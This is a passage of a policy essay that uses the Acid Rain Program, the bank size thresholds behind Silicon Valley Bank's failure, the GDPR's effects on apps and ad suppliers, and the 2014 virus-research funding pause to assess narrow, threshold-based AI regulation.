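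The official figures show sulphur dioxide emissions, in millions of tons, from covered and uncovered units before and after the first phase began. The first row includes the units that joined through the special provisions.

| | 1985 | 1990 | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the first phase | 10.5 | 9.7 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| Other units | 5.1 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| Total | 15.6 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 11.9 |

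The covered units had 28 percent of the generating capacity but produced 62 percent of the emissions in 1990, so a rule for a minority of units applied to most of the emissions. In the first year, the covered units' emissions fell by 34 percent, while those of the other units rose by 5 percent.

Part of that rise could be leakage, if companies shifted generation from covered units to uncovered ones. Even if leakage explains the whole rise, it offset only 0.3 million of the 2.7 million tons saved, or 11 percent. The true share is probably lower, because emissions at the uncovered units had already been growing by about 0.1 million tons a year.

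Congress also planned for leakage. A company that cut output at a covered unit and made up for it at an uncovered one generally had to bring the second unit into the program or give up allowances. AI rules have no equivalent, so if a frontier developer moved research to a smaller partner, none of the state laws would automatically extend the developer's duties to that partner.

The program caused only part of the fall in emissions. Railways had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming cheaper to transport, and some plants would have switched to it anyway. Emissions at the covered units had fallen by 1.7 million tons before the units needed any allowances, although some owners were probably preparing for the deadline. An older official summary, also called *Acid Rain Program*, put the covered units' 1995 emissions almost 40 percent below the level the law required. Owners had a reason to cut emissions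 that much, because they could save spare allowances for the stricter second phase.

### Who volunteered to join

The program let owners volunteer units that it didn't yet cover. In theory this saves money, because a company can cut emissions at a volunteered unit when that is cheaper than cutting them at a covered one. But a volunteered unit's allowances depended largely on its past emissions. A unit that had since become cleaner would receive more than it needed, and its owner could sell the surplus to the owner of a dirtier plant.

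*Voluntary Compliance with Market-Based Environmental Policy* (Montero, 1999) estimated what the plants that volunteered would have emitted if they had stayed out. Most would have emitted less than their allowances anyway. They joined to collect the surplus allowances, each of which let another plant emit one more ton.

Montero (2009), in *Volunteering for market-based environmental regulation*, found that the volunteers had only a small effect on the program as a whole, but the damage from surplus allowances tended to outweigh the savings from flexibility. According to the paper, that result depended partly on low allowance prices, so Congress wasn't necessarily wrong to allow volunteers when it wrote the law.

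Voluntary AI agreements probably attract companies in a similar way, since a developer that already tests its models and employs safety staff gives up little by promising to do so. Companies that join get no permits to sell, so their membership doesn't let others do more dangerous work. But it could still mislead a government that judges how much behaviour has changed by counting signatures.

### Bank size thresholds

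After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to apply stricter standards to banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. These standards covered capital, liquidity (enough cash and easily sold assets to meet withdrawals), stress tests, and plans for an orderly closure. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion. The Fed could still apply stricter standards to groups between $100 billion and $250 billion, and in 2019 it adopted milder standards for many of them.

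Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, grew quickly under the new thresholds. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its 2023 review of the bank's failure state that SVB's assets rose from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, and that it faced no heightened standards during that growth. Under the old $50 billion threshold, it would have been in the stricter group throughout that period.

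Crossing the new threshold didn't bring the full rules into force either. SVB's average assets passed $100 billion in June 2021, but because of transition periods its first stress test by the Fed would have taken place in 2024. A company that triples in two years, as SVB did, grows by about 72 percent a year:

growth per year = √(211 / 71) ≈ 1.72

If a bank triples in size in two years, and it gets those two years to prepare for the rules for $100 billion banks, it will be a $300 billion bank by the time they apply. Transition periods make sense for a company that grows by 5 percent a year, but they leave a fast-growing company under rules meant for a much smaller one.

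Supervision lagged for the same reason. In 2018 the Fed had also raised the threshold for its large-bank supervision team from $50 billion to $100 billion. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, the change delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. About eight people supervised the bank before it moved to the large-bank team in 2021, and about 20 afterwards. The new team found it awkward to lower the bank's satisfactory rating soon after colleagues had confirmed it.

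### Whether stricter rules would have saved Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve calculated how SVB would have fared under the rules in force before 2018. Its most useful test was the liquidity coverage ratio:

liquidity coverage ratio = easily sold assets / expected net withdrawals in a 30-day crisis

The full rule requires a ratio of at least 100 percent. SVB's ratio would have been about 91 percent in December 2022 and 83 percent in February 2023, when the bank would have been roughly $14 billion short. SVB would have passed a milder version, which counts only 70 percent of the expected withdrawals, with a ratio of about 103 percent in December and 102.5 percent in February. Applying the rule to SVB would therefore have revealed the problem only if the requirement was also strict.

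The old $50 billion threshold wouldn't have triggered the full liquidity rule either, because that rule applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB met only the foreign-exposure test. This supports letting either of two tests trigger a duty, as Casper and colleagues recommend for AI. The Fed warned, though, that SVB might have kept its size or foreign exposure down if the old rules had remained.

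An extra $14 billion alone wouldn't have stopped the run on SVB. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and managers expected them to take another $100 billion the next day. The Fed thought stricter standards would probably have made the bank more resilient but might not have prevented its failure. SVB might have managed its money differently if it had been publishing a ratio below 100 percent every quarter.

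Stress tests might have helped less. SVB lost money because rising interest rates reduced the value of the bonds it held. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that the Fed's harshest scenario for 2022 assumed that rates on government bonds would fall. Evaluators of AI models face the same difficulty, since a test for one danger can give false confidence about another.

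Reviewers still disagree about why SVB failed. The 2023 review blamed the bank's managers first, then its supervisors. When SVB failed, supervisors had 31 unresolved complaints against it, about three times as many as for similar banks. The review also blamed the looser rules and pressure on supervisors to be less assertive. Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, hired the consulting firm Starling Trust Sciences to investigate again. The firm's initial findings blamed a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisors, not deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*.

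That first report, from September 2026, only reassessed three earlier government reviews, according to Campbell's *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (2026). In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators had questioned the firm's independence because of its apparent ties to Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 changes that Bowman had voted for. But the Fed had also reviewed itself in 2023, and its *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes that review as a quick internal study of limited scope.

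Starling's second report came out on 30 November, and the final one is due in early 2027. According to CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026), Starling found that supervisors knew of major weaknesses months before SVB failed but did not fix the central problem, interest rate risk. Both explanations may be right, because a higher threshold exempted SVB from the stricter rules and hesitant supervisors made poor use of the rules that still applied.

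For AI, the calculation about growth matters more than the argument over blame. A revenue test based on the previous calendar year, such as California's, has the same weakness as the bank transition periods, because it can be slow to cover a fast-growing developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan's entity-based trigger would also count the spending a company plans for the current year, so it would cover such a developer sooner.

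### Activity that moves across the boundary

In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008), the British economist Charles Goodhart explained why strict rules for some financial companies push business towards others. A rule that has any effect usually makes the companies it covers less profitable. Investors and customers can then get better terms from companies just outside the boundary, so business moves there. In a crisis, frightened investors move their money back to the protected banks, and the companies outside the boundary collapse. On this argument, business moving away is a sign that a rule is strict enough to have an effect, while a mild rule may not cause any to move.

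American mortgage lending shifted toward less regulated firms, as Goodhart described. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) studied lenders that don't take deposits and therefore escape most bank rules. These lenders' share of new home loans nearly doubled from 2007 to 2015, and they gained most where regulation constrained banks most. In the paper's model, regulation accounted for about 60 percent of the growth and better technology for about 30 percent. That split depends on the model, but far more activity moved beyond the reach of the rules than could have under the Acid Rain Program.

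A mortgage borrower can sign with another lender the same week, while electricity customers in 1995 mostly had to buy from the company that ran the local wires. AI customers can switch about as easily as borrowers. Frontier research is harder to move because it needs scarce chips and experienced staff, but a strict limit would create an incentive to move both to companies outside the rule.

### The General Data Protection Regulation and new apps

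The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018 to any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the organisation is based. It gives people rights over their data, requires a legal basis such as consent for using it, and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of annual revenue, whichever is higher. Both Google and a person who writes a simple phone app that collects users' locations must follow it.

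Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019, checking every three months which had disappeared and which were new. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter before the GDPR took effect, and 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when it did. In the year around that date, about 1.1 million more apps disappeared than expected from the earlier rate, and roughly a third of all available apps disappeared.

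The arrival of new apps also slowed sharply. Because the researchers found some apps only months after release, they compared groups of apps at the same age. The logarithm of the number of new apps was 0.639 lower after the law than before, so:

change in new apps = e^(−0.639) − 1 ≈ −47.2 percent

The apps that left had been little used, together averaging 3.3 percent of the market. The loss of new apps mattered more, because the number that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent. That was nearly as large as the fall in new apps overall, which suggests that developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about 32 percent of the benefit they got from apps, not counting any gain in privacy.

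Their study had no proper control group. The GDPR affected developers almost everywhere, so apps from Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan left at about the same rates as European ones. A critique by the University of Oxford (2022) offered another explanation for the missing apps, which was that Google had begun a large purge of outdated and low-quality apps. The number of apps in Google's store started to drop in March 2018, almost two months before the law applied. Apple had removed old apps all along, and the number in its store stayed level in the quarter when the law took effect.

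The critique casts serious doubt on the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of apps. Janßen and colleagues surveyed German developers, and one in seven said they had removed an app because of the law, though developers who had gone out of business couldn't answer. The finding about new apps is stronger because, on their figures, new arrivals also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's purge can't explain. The fall began before the law applied, which could mean that developers were planning ahead or that the market was becoming crowded.

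The law also made apps somewhat less intrusive. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a user's contacts or location, fell from about 50 percent to about 44 percent, though part of that fall continued an older trend.

### The General Data Protection Regulation and large companies

Many websites rely on outside companies for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) covers which of these suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the GDPR took effect. A week after it took effect, websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and Google and Facebook gained most. Market concentration, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, rose by 17 percent.

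Both changes had largely disappeared by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. The study therefore suggests that a broad rule gave the largest companies a temporary advantage, which lasted longer where enforcement seemed likely.

A broad AI law that imposed the same paperwork on every developer could likewise hold back start-ups more than frontier developers. The data are much weaker evidence about broad limits on chips, which the largest developers need most. The EU also did not write the GDPR to slow hazardous research, although data protection rules account for most of the known delays to AI releases in Europe.

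The GDPR did well at limiting leakage. A developer couldn't escape it by moving to another country, because it applies based on where users are. A rule on AI products could do the same by covering every model available to people in a large market, but it wouldn't work for a model that a company keeps abroad for its own research.

### The pause in funding for virus experiments

On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious among mammals through the air. Supporters of the research hoped to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic, and critics feared that an altered virus would escape. That summer government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and a dangerous flu virus, and staff had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom.

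In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets. They extended the pause to about a year, then resumed the experiments where their governments allowed it.

The government's pause took effect for new funding on the day it was announced because it needed no legislation. Officials asked scientists who already had federal grants to stop voluntarily, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, wrote to those affected. Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, said in 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency had later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS.

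Nearly half of the halted virus research projects restarted before the pause ended. An agency could grant an exemption if the work was urgently needed for public health or national security. Some of the MERS researchers were trying to adapt the virus to mice so that they could test vaccines and drugs. The halt was aimed at only three kinds of virus, but it still stopped useful work, and officials needed weeks or months to resolve those cases.

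Nobody has measured how much the pause reduced the risk of an accident. The evidence is a count of projects with no comparison group. Some of the scientists also probably worked on related questions during the pause. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began to review risky proposals one by one.

### Research without federal money

The pause didn't bind private laboratories, universities using their own money or foreign governments. The announcement encouraged them to join voluntarily, but no agency was responsible for counting their experiments, so the amount of leakage is unknown. It was probably small in the United States, because the federal government pays for much of the country's academic virology and few companies had a commercial reason to make flu more contagious. A frontier AI developer has customers and investors to pay for its research, so withholding government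 grants would hardly affect it.

Even federally funded work could be hard to classify. In 2016 the NIH asked whether the pause covered experiments on bat coronaviruses in a project run by EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. It decided that the pause didn't cover them, but required the group to report any large increase in a virus's growth. In 2023 the US health department's inspector general found that the NIH hadn't monitored the project effectively and that one progress report had arrived nearly two years late. The viruses described in that work were too distantly related to the virus that causes Covid-19 to have become it. Whether a pause covers an experiment can depend, as it did here, on a scientist's prediction of the result. A ban on AI research that is "likely" to produce dangerous capabilities would depend on the same kind of prediction.

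The 2017 review system extended to other viruses and bacteria that might cause a pandemic, but it still covered only research with federal health funding. In May 2025, more than ten years after the pause began, an executive order required officials to plan oversight of dangerous experiments that receive no federal money.

### Speed, leakage and later widening

| | First proposal to first duty | Leakage | Later change in coverage |
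|---|---|---|---|
| Acid Rain Program | About 5½ years | At most 11 percent of the first year's cut | Widened in 2000, as the original law required |
| Stricter bank standards | About 5 years for most | Large in mortgage lending | Narrowed in 2018 and 2019 |
| GDPR | About 6⅓ years | Little, because the law follows the user | Broad from the start |
| Virus funding pause | Immediate for new grants | Unknown | More pathogens in 2017, but still only federal funding |

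Narrow coverage did little to speed up laws that needed a legislature and detailed rules. The Acid Rain Program covered only 263 units but took nearly as long to bind them as the GDPR took to bind most businesses in Europe. The virus pause was fast because the government controlled the funding and could stop it. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic was fast for a similar reason.

Of the narrow rules, the Acid Rain Program widened most reliably. Congress named the first group and set the date for the second in the same 1990 law, so the expansion didn't need another vote. The program's coverage has stayed wide, with 3,236 units subject to its sulphur dioxide rules in 2023, according to EPA's *Progress Report*. Bank supervision, by contrast, narrowed. Banks between the old and new thresholds had good reasons to lobby for relief, and by 2018 memories of the crisis had faded. California's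 SB 53 is more like the bank rules because it leaves any widening to a future legislature.

### How AI differs

A coal-burning unit in 2000 was much like the same unit in 1995, so Congress could plan five years ahead. AI developers would outrun such a timetable. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling 2.8-fold a year, then after five years it will have fallen by:

2.8^5 ≈ 172

A law that covered models above 10^26 FLOP today would have to cover everything above about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in five years to keep covering models of the same ability. Legislators could write a falling threshold into the statute, but they would have to guess the rate from very little data. It might be better to let a regulator adjust the threshold within limits set by the law.

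AI is also easier to copy than power generation. When one power station installed a scrubber, neighbouring stations didn't become dirtier, and they couldn't quickly duplicate its generator. AI companies learn from each other's models and publications, and anyone can copy the weights of an open model in hours. Virus research is closer to AI in this respect, because a laboratory can often repeat a published method. It is therefore especially unfortunate that there is no count of experiments outside federal funding.

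Late correction is also less harmful in some industries than in others. Sulphur dioxide does its damage year by year, so a cut made five years late still prevents the harm of every later year. When SVB failed, the government guaranteed all of its deposits within two days. This was initially estimated to cost the deposit insurance fund about $20 billion, which other banks then had to repay. Governments have no comparable remedy for an escaped virus, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it.

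Long transition periods worked well for coal plants, but they are therefore a poor model for the most dangerous AI research. Under the virus pause, officials stopped the work first and decided on exemptions afterwards. The same approach to AI would give more protection against irreversible harm, but officials would need to process exemptions quickly because safety research and medical projects would also be waiting.
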